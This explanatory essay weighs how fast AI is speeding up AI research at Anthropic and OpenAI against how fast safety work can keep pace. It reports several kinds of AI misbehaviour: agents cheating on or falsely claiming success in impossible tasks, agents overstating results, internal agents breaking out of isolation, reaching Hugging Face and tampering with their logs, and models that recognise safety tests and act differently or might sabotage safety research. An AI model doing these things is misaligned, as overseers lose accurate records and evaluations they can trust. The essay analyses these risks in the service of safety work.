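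METR then let six AI models work on the record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. Two older models made no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements. METR defines a model's "expenditure horizon" as the budget above which people are better value than the model. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, compared with roughly $250,000 worth of human work over the whole contest. These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If each 1 per cent improvement by people is assumed to cost $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400.

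The agents' shallow ideas fit the apple-picking model. The contest's maintainer described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's. Human contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one told METR that the bottleneck had been ideas, not computing power. That is to be expected when a training run takes two minutes. At a leading company, testing a new training method at full size can cost millions of dollars, so the contest provides much better evidence about judgement than about computing power.

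METR's study is also limited evidence of how capable agents will be next year. Three days after it came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the lead in a test of unfamiliar games, scoring 30.2 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. METR also tested agents only on their own, although most researchers work with AI. Agents that add little by themselves could still save a good researcher a lot of time.

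### How long each round takes

In economists' standard equation, capability improves at a rate proportional to a power of its current level. If the exponent is above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord objects that this result comes from the choice of equation, since growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

Growth can keep speeding up while the growing quantity, A, stays finite on every date. This happens if A grows at a rate proportional to A log A. For example, A might be the number of AI researchers, each of whom gets a little more done as the number of colleagues rises. If there are ten at the start and the logarithm of their number doubles every year, there are 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three.

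To tell the two kinds of growth apart, Ord adds up the time that each small gain takes. If the rate of improvement is f(A), the time needed to get from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to infinity

This total is infinite for A × log A but finite for A × (log A)², which grows only slightly faster, so in the second case capability reaches infinity on a definite date.

Real improvement also comes in steps, because a company has to build each new AI before that AI can help build the next. Suppose each step takes three months, and the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight and the fourth by 16. After a year AI is 1,024 times as capable, and if the pattern continues, the second year multiplies that by 67 million. But capability never becomes infinite, because only four steps fit into a year and each adds a finite amount.

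If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, and the first takes three months, infinitely many rounds fit into six months. Capability then reaches infinity even if each round adds only one point. Ord concludes that a true singularity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Rounds of one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on would shrink too slowly. The first 10,000 would take less than ten months, but the total would grow without limit.

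Ord thinks the generation time probably has a minimum. An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, and the gains soon run out. Better training takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. AI could greatly shorten each of these loops without bringing any of them close to zero.

If the rounds of improvement can't get shorter than some minimum, progress would settle into steady exponential growth, though possibly at a very high rate. For example, if each round improves AI by 10 per cent, three-month rounds improve it by 46 per cent a year. If AI shortens the rounds to one week and no further, it improves about 140-fold a year. Ord therefore expects growth in an explosion to speed up while the rounds get shorter, then continue at a fast and steady rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some ceiling.

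This also limits what companies could learn from the thresholds that economists calculate. Returns above the threshold today are evidence for an explosion, but later returns could be lower. If METR's time horizon became infinite, it would mean only that AI never failed at the kinds of task in METR's test, not necessarily that its intelligence was infinite. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which would be easier to measure than intelligence.

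### Early and late limits

The sooner a limit takes effect, the more time it leaves for safety work. If a shortage of chips or the need for human approval limited progress to twice today's speed, the nine doublings in the calculation by Chan and colleagues would take 24 months instead of 17, giving safety researchers seven more months. A limit of 30 times today's speed, as in Davidson's example, would give them no extra time, because progress would be only about 12 times as fast as today by the end of the ninth doubling.

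If agents run out of easy gains, safety researchers could get pauses between models. With a new generation every six months, they might spend most of that time studying systems that were improving at only the human pace. A minimum time between generations could also help, depending on how long it was. Researchers would have four new systems a year to examine if a company released one every three months, but 52 if it released one every week, far too many to study each closely.

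The loop would probably reach the limits of software itself much later. Forethought estimates that after AI can do all of AI research, software could still improve by the equivalent of six to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Reaching that limit would end the explosion, but by then AI would probably be far more capable than the people trying to control it.

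## How much AI speeds up AI research today

METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. This is the most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research, because METR saw the scores of models that Anthropic had not released. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding the company back.

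### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR and gave it free use of its models, but METR took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and remove confidential material from the published text. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

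The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. After also considering evidence other than benchmarks, most of the METR team settled on a doubling,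 within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no other change in pace. Adding the newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR is therefore unlikely to have found an acceleration just because it expected one.

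The choice of starting date does not obviously exaggerate the result either. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already fast. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index had sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. But that earlier acceleration coincided with the first models that reason at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. Progress can evidently become almost twice as fast because training methods change, without AI doing much of the research.

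METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration under way in October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would speed it up by only about a quarter. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher there told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

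Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions covered METR's reasons for crediting AI, details of possible bottlenecks, forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if one accepts premise 1, but readers must now trust METR on the questions that matter most for premise 2. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

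### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report, published three months earlier, that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read a private version, and Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

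A factor of 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatic" acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and it concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

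In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had praised Anthropic for revealing so much, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. The omission here was modest, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The delay is a bigger problem, because at twice the old pace, Anthropic makes six months of its former progress in the three months between its report and METR's correction. Outside safety researchers would be making plans based on outdated information about the company.

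### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must multiply researchers' work by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that multiplier at about ten. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. Computing power for training was not growing faster than before, so better methods must have supplied all the extra speed. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from methods, because computing power still contributes only one. Methods would then have to improve three times as fast. If methods normally contributed two units out of three, they would have to improve 2.5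 times as fast. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step goes from methods to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In the standard formula, research effort is then the square root of the product of labour and computing power. With the same computing power, doubling research effort takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

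In the third step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift has to be about tenfold, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

The economists' growth model can show how much the uplift depends on each assumption. Suppose that methods normally improve efficiency 2.5-fold a year, that AI has doubled this pace for six months, and that the returns to research are 1. Efficiency is then about 1.6 times what it would have been without AI, so keeping up the doubled pace takes about 3.2 times the normal research effort instead of twice. Squaring 3.2 gives an uplift of about ten. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

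| Change to the example | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 |
| Ideas do not get harder to find | 4 |
| Returns to research are 2 | 6 |
| The doubled pace has lasted a year | 25 |
| Experiments get twice the usual computing power | 5 |
| Labour counts for two-thirds of research effort | 6 |
| Labour counts for one-third of research effort | 32 |
| AI has tripled the pace of methods | 56 |

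A speedup of about ten times is a reasonable central guess, but METR's estimate is also compatible with four or thirty. Cotra thinks ten fits surprisingly well with reports from Anthropic's employees, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Those reports came from informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Because the range of possible answers is so wide, the agreement does little to confirm the calculation.

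The calculation is more useful as a test of the bottleneck argument. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort, so AI that only saved labour could not have made methods improve 2.5 or three times as fast. If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, either chips limit research less than that elasticity implies or AI also helps researchers get more out of their chips. Either would make premise 2 more plausible, although a limit could still appear at higher speeds.

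Cotra's tenfold uplift is equivalent to everyone thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

### The companies' own figures

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that each of its engineers was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the figure would imply for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model Kwa tried gives an uplift above two, and one standard formula gives 2.83, the square root of eight. If half the new code were padding, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and the same formula would give an uplift of two. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

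Tom's Hardware adds that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged. In May, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Nobody had audited these figures, which appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public and had a reason to impress investors. Anthropic also has a reason to report less acceleration when a high figure would trigger its own safety rules, so it is hard to say whether its figures are more likely to be too high or too low.

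OpenAI has published two reports called *Research acceleration*. In the first, from September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the second, from November, it estimated that its agents had completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

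How much time these success rates save depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to start again whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the average task takes 2.8 hours of the person's time, only slightly less than doing it alone. At 46 per cent, it takes 2.1 hours, so the person works about 1.4 times as fast. A steady rise in reliability can therefore produce little benefit for a long time and then a noticeable one. The rates also apply only to tasks that staff chose to delegate, and they could change if staff delegated more ambitious ones.

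OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but spending on this scale suggests that it finds the agents valuable. The spending doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

### What people say about their own speed

Self-reports deserve caution because they have been badly wrong before. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is now better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about what AI can do.

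METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial but concluded that its new estimate of how much AI speeds up developers was likely to be too low. Some developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might have had to do them without it. The study probably also missed many of the heaviest AI users. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made these problems worse. People who find AI more useful are harder to persuade to work without it, so a company running a trial to test the 15 per cent threshold would have to prevent staff from choosing which tasks to include.

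A survey of technical workers gives a rough idea of the change since then. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent worked three times as fast with AI but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR saw some reasons to doubt that the gains were this large. Even so, the gap between speed and value suggests that the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's polls, which also concerned speed, would be considerably lower if staff counted only valuable work.

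Survey estimates of AI's uplift also depend on how the question is worded. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines Anthropic's earlier report of a fourfold uplift. On one straightforward reading, AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI had reached this level. Engineers who produce code four times as fast might honestly answer "four" to a loosely worded question, even if AI's overall benefit fell far short of that. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, because the sample was small, the framing was questionable, and people tend to judge their own productivity poorly. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

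### Agents that do the research alone

Agents working alone have produced much less impressive results in experiments. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After the models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had the advantage of already knowing of the human method, did better but still didn't match it.

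This was a demanding test on a single problem. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and other researchers had probably spent months on ideas that did not. A typical human researcher with the same task and budget might also have fallen well short. The overstated write-ups are a more general concern, because a company that relied on such agents would need people to check the agents' conclusions.

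Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published, so the agents could not look them up. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had already answered these questions rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, and these researchers may be hard on an answer that differs from their own, though they are also the people best able to spot a mistake in it.

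### Why both sets of results can be true

Agents can make research much faster without being able to do it alone. Suppose researchers spend two days choosing an idea, 14 building and running the experiments, and four interpreting the results. If AI cuts the 14 days to four, the project takes ten days instead of 20, and research goes twice as fast. An agent that had to do the whole project could still fail by choosing a poor idea or misreading the results. The Anthropic researcher who reported trying many more ideas was describing this kind of gain, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues succeeded at building and running experiments.

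METR's estimate also concerns progress on well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. METR understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which implied that this could change soon. Part of the difference may also come from Anthropic's staff having access to models that the public did not.

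METR's findings support the first half of premise 2, that progress becomes much faster, at least for one company and for work that is easy to grade. They don't settle whether progress would then keep accelerating. In the example, even if AI did the middle part instantly, the other six days would remain, so research could go at most 3.3 times as fast as before. To speed it up further, AI would have to get better at choosing ideas and interpreting results. The experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on projects that needed those skills, and the agents fell short. This is evidence that AI cannot yet sustain runaway progress without people, but it doesn't show that AI will still be unable to next year, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short tasks in seven months.

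Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR compared only two periods, which isn't enough to tell whether it does, but another year of data would help. If progress in the year to October 2027 is again about 1.9 times the old rate, AI will have sped up research only once, whereas if it is 3.6 times, the speed-up will have compounded. Safety researchers might not want to wait for that data, because if the speed-up does compound, much of the time for their work will have gone by then.

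### Measurements that could settle it

Benchmarks may soon stop being useful for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on the company's own benchmarks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

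One alternative is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so the loss curve would not show a speedup that came mainly from that stage.

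Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing what share of AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. The first measure would be the most relevant to premise 2. If companies reported it regularly, alongside the pace of progress, outsiders could see whether research speeds up further as the human share shrinks. Anthropic has published a snapshot of all three. Outside checks will matter here too. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

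## Whether safety work speeds up as well

The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic concerns what AI models can do. This doubling leaves less time for safety work only if AI helps safety researchers less than it helps their colleagues, as premise 3 assumes. Suppose making AI safe takes five steps of two years each, and the threshold is 12 years away. If AI research and safety research both go 1.5 times as fast, the threshold is eight years away and the five steps take six years and eight months, so the safety work still finishes in time.

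If only AI research speeds up, the safety researchers will have completed four steps when the threshold is reached. Hiring more of them may not help. If each step depends on the results of the one before and takes two years however many people work on it, a team twice the size will still finish in year ten, two years after the threshold.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that safety work depends more than other AI research on ideas that build on earlier ones. He thought a safe AI would take more mathematics and insight, whereas people could assemble an unsafe one from many separate pieces and a lot of computing power. Economic growth pays for more researchers and chips, so it would help the unsafe kind more. He therefore suspected that slower growth was good news, and preferred a world in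 which time ran out in 2055 rather than 2035. He did not propose deliberately slowing the economy, which he thought would achieve little and might be risky.

Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that slowing safety work and AI research equally only postpones the outcome. The other was that the chip industry already had so much money that more would hardly speed it up, while the tiny safety field could use any extra money. Since 2022, far more money has bought far more computing power, which counts against the second objection.

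Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, illustrated the argument with invented figures. Suppose safety takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once, and the other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each. If the threshold is 26 years away and a project brings it forward by two, only 24 years remain and the long pieces will be unfinished, even if the project completes all the other work. Soares was answering researchers who defend work on AI capabilities by saying that it helps safety even more. He thought it usually helped with the work that many people can share, which was not what held safety back.

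Soares expected that a large team could share the work of observing how AI models behave. Finding the right concepts might take much longer, because a field sometimes has to train a new generation on flawed ideas before anyone finds better ones. He has observed that talented newcomers to safety research tend to start new lines of research instead of speeding up existing ones.

Losing two years changes the outcome in this example only because the threshold comes just after the long pieces end. If the threshold were 40 years away, the researchers could lose two years and still finish in time, and if it were ten years away, they would fail even without the loss. Nobody knows how long the work will take, but if it is equally likely to take any time up to 50 years, each lost year raises the chance of failure by two percentage points.

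Extra staff can speed up most steps at least a little. In the five-step project, suppose that people can divide up 40 per cent of the work in each step, such as running experiments. Doubling the staff halves the time for that part, so each step takes about 19 months instead of 24. The whole project then takes exactly eight years, which is just short enough to make up for the earlier threshold. If people can divide up less than 40 per cent, doubling the staff is not enough.

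### When an hour of safety work is worth most

Long projects need an early start, but early work can be wasted. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour spent on preventing a catastrophe does the most good. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Early researchers may study the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved later with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific danger was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

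He thought other kinds of work could be worth ten times as much if done early. A field's direction is easier to change before many people have committed to the wrong one, and an hour of recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of work later. Another reason to start early was that some steps have to be done in sequence, but he was least certain of this reason. Examples from business suggested that such work needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

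Ord therefore recommended putting more effort into direction, skills and growth for a decade, and concentrating on research in the decades after that. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Someone who followed Ord's advice exactly would have turned to research in 2024, three years earlier. Three years would be enough if the business examples are a good guide, but would cover only one and a half steps of the five-step project.

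Ord later added a reason to do some research early, crediting his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt with the idea. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each hour of early research will count for more. The forecasts of November 2026 make early research look more important for this reason than it did in 2014. They also remove most of the case for waiting, since researchers no longer have to guess what kind of system they will be dealing with.

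### Handing safety research to AI

Both arguments assume that people do the research. Adding people can't shorten a step that depends on one person's train of thought, but an AI that thinks ten times as fast might. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that a company can use extra computing power to let each AI researcher reason for longer, instead of running more AI researchers. Serial time would then constrain research much less, although experiments and human review would still take time.

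The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) makes a detailed case for this approach. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI act as people intend. Carlsmith proposes aiming first for an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". Building one can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence could do the same job, and it is probably much easier. People might therefore have to solve only this easier problem themselves.

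In an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argued for using the most advanced AI to make AI development safer. He worries most about the alternative in which large numbers of fast AI systems do the research that improves AI, while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce.

AI has to start helping with safety research early enough for the work to be finished before the threshold. In the five-step project, with the threshold eight years away, suppose AI becomes useful for safety research after five years. Researchers then have three years to do what would take five at the original pace, so they have to work about 1.7 times as fast. If the help comes after seven years, they have to do three years of work in one.

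Automated safety research would also weaken premise 4. If a company had a trustworthy AI safety researcher at the threshold, it could hold back its next model and finish the missing step in months. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of top-level alignment research, so somebody will probably have a suitable system for a while before control is lost. But that period could be short, and he considers having too little time or investment in it an extremely serious way to fail.

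### What AI agents have achieved in safety research

Carlsmith thinks AI will take over some kinds of research more easily than others, depending on how people judge the results. A lot of capabilities research aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Much alignment research is like ordinary science, in which experiments and proofs settle most questions. But some of it is conceptual, like philosophy, and people can do little to check it except think about it. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first, then using it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work.

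Early results are encouraging for problems with a clear score. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working alone found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It describes agents that improve scores on alignment metrics, create test situations and watch other models for misconduct. People still choose the targets and decide what the results mean.

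One alignment metric shows how much still depends on human judgement. In experiments introduced in 2023, a weak model trains a stronger one, much as people may have to train an AI more capable than themselves. Suppose the weak model scores 60 on a test, and the stronger one scores 80 after training on correct answers but 75 after training on the weak model's answers. The metric is the share of the 20-point gap that the stronger model recovers with the weak model's answers, here three-quarters. A computer can calculate this share, and agents can try thousands of ways to raise it, but it does not show whether a method that works between two language models would also work between people and a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues expect that at a later stage agents would have to invent such metrics themselves, work that is much harder to check.

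Agents also behave badly when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. The testers could recognise the false claims because they knew the tasks had no solution. Safety researchers don't know beforehand whether a line of work has a solution, so a false success would be harder to spot.

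These results provide little evidence about conceptual research, but they suggest that, if people check the work closely, AI can already speed up experimental safety research, as AlphaEvolve did for Google DeepMind's safety probes.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about mistakes by AI agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything. Safety research ends in a judgement about how likely the next AI is to be dangerous. To make that judgement, researchers have to decide how much a test on a harmless model reveals about a dangerous one and how to combine many pieces of evidence, and people often get both wrong.

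Combining evidence is risky because the pieces may share a flaw. Suppose a company runs five tests, each of which misses a dangerous AI one time in five. All five would miss it only once in 3,125 times if they failed independently, but one time in five if they all failed for the same reason. AI agents with the same training are likely to miss the same things, so a thousand of their studies might add much less evidence than a thousand studies by different people.

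Training can also make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers notice 90 of them. If training penalises the agent for the mistakes they notice, the agent learns to avoid those 90 but keeps making the other 10, so its work looks flawless to the reviewers. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

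Carlsmith takes comfort from the fact that capabilities research has some of the same problems. Poor judgement slows the automation of that research too, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* was less hopeful, arguing that companies can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue and can recover from a failed model, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement and may not allow a second attempt.

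Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that other sciences correct their mistakes through trial and error, but that one overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone noticed the mistake. This argument is too pessimistic about ordinary misconduct, which companies can observe in today's models and learn from. It is much more convincing about an AI that would misbehave only when it could get away with it, because no earlier failure would reveal the problem.

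Research on these remedies is unfinished. One is to train agents on safety questions that people can check and hope the agents do equally well on questions that people can't check. Another is to break a hard question into parts small enough for people to judge, but this does not yet solve the problem of evidence with shared flaws.

### Agents that cannot be trusted

An AI might also do bad safety work on purpose. Carlsmith distinguishes sabotaging research from withholding good research the AI could have done. Withholding may be harder to detect, because a company that sees mediocre results may conclude that its AI is not good enough yet. He thinks it might be possible to get useful research even from such an AI, but calls the idea "quite scary".

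A recent incident shows that agents can already act against their operators' instructions. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Safety researchers depend on accurate records, so they would have to protect them from the agents doing the work. The incident doesn't show, however, that OpenAI's agents wanted to undermine safety research.

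Close supervision is also becoming less common. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Checking every result limits how much safety research can speed up, but if people check only a few, they have to trust the agents more.

### How companies divide the work

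Even a perfectly trustworthy AI researcher helps safety only if a company assigns it to safety work. A small share of AI researchers could still be a large number. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that OpenAI could run 2 million AI researchers on a tenth of its capacity, and one per cent of those would be 20,000.

If safety takes a fixed amount of work, 1 per cent of these fast researchers, or 20,000, might finish it even while the other 1.98 million improve AI. If every more capable model brings new dangers, the share of researchers working on safety matters more than their number. Bowkis and colleagues expect the second case, because a more capable AI has more ways to misbehave and produces research that is harder to evaluate. Safety experiments also need chips, which a company could otherwise use to improve its next model.

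MIRI anticipated that interest in safety would likely rise as powerful AI got closer, but that investment in capabilities might rise just as much. Safety work could therefore grow enormously without catching up with capabilities work.

Outsiders have no independently checked figure for the split, which Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment. To settle the question, companies would need to report not just their total spending on safety, but also how much of their AI labour goes to safety and how much of the resulting work people have checked.

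### Models that suspect a test

Safety evidence can also get worse as AI improves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a tenth of the situations it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. Testers would see misbehaviour in one test out of 20 if the model suspected half of all tests, but in only one out of 250 if it suspected 96 per cent. In the second case, they would need over twelve times as many tests to collect the same number of examples, and might conclude that the model was safe.

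The 96 per cent figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it was suspicious. Considering that a situation might be a test is also weaker than believing that it is one. And if the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use, it should behave much the same there, so the tests would still be accurate. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from ordinary use and acts differently in each.

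Anthropic examined its models' internal states during automated audits to see whether they act differently when they suspect they are being tested, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the models' behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse, so outsiders cannot correct the test results for this effect. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that models might suspect tests more often than the company believed.

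A model that recognises a safety test can look safer than it is. Capability tests are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model that recognises a maths test can deliberately do badly but can't get the right answers just by knowing that it is a test. This difference is a strong reason to expect safety research to fall behind, because researchers have to improve safety tests just to keep the evidence as good as it was.

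The same applies to monitoring models in use. Companies commonly have one AI review another's actions and written reasoning so that they can stop the second AI before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Laws and institutions

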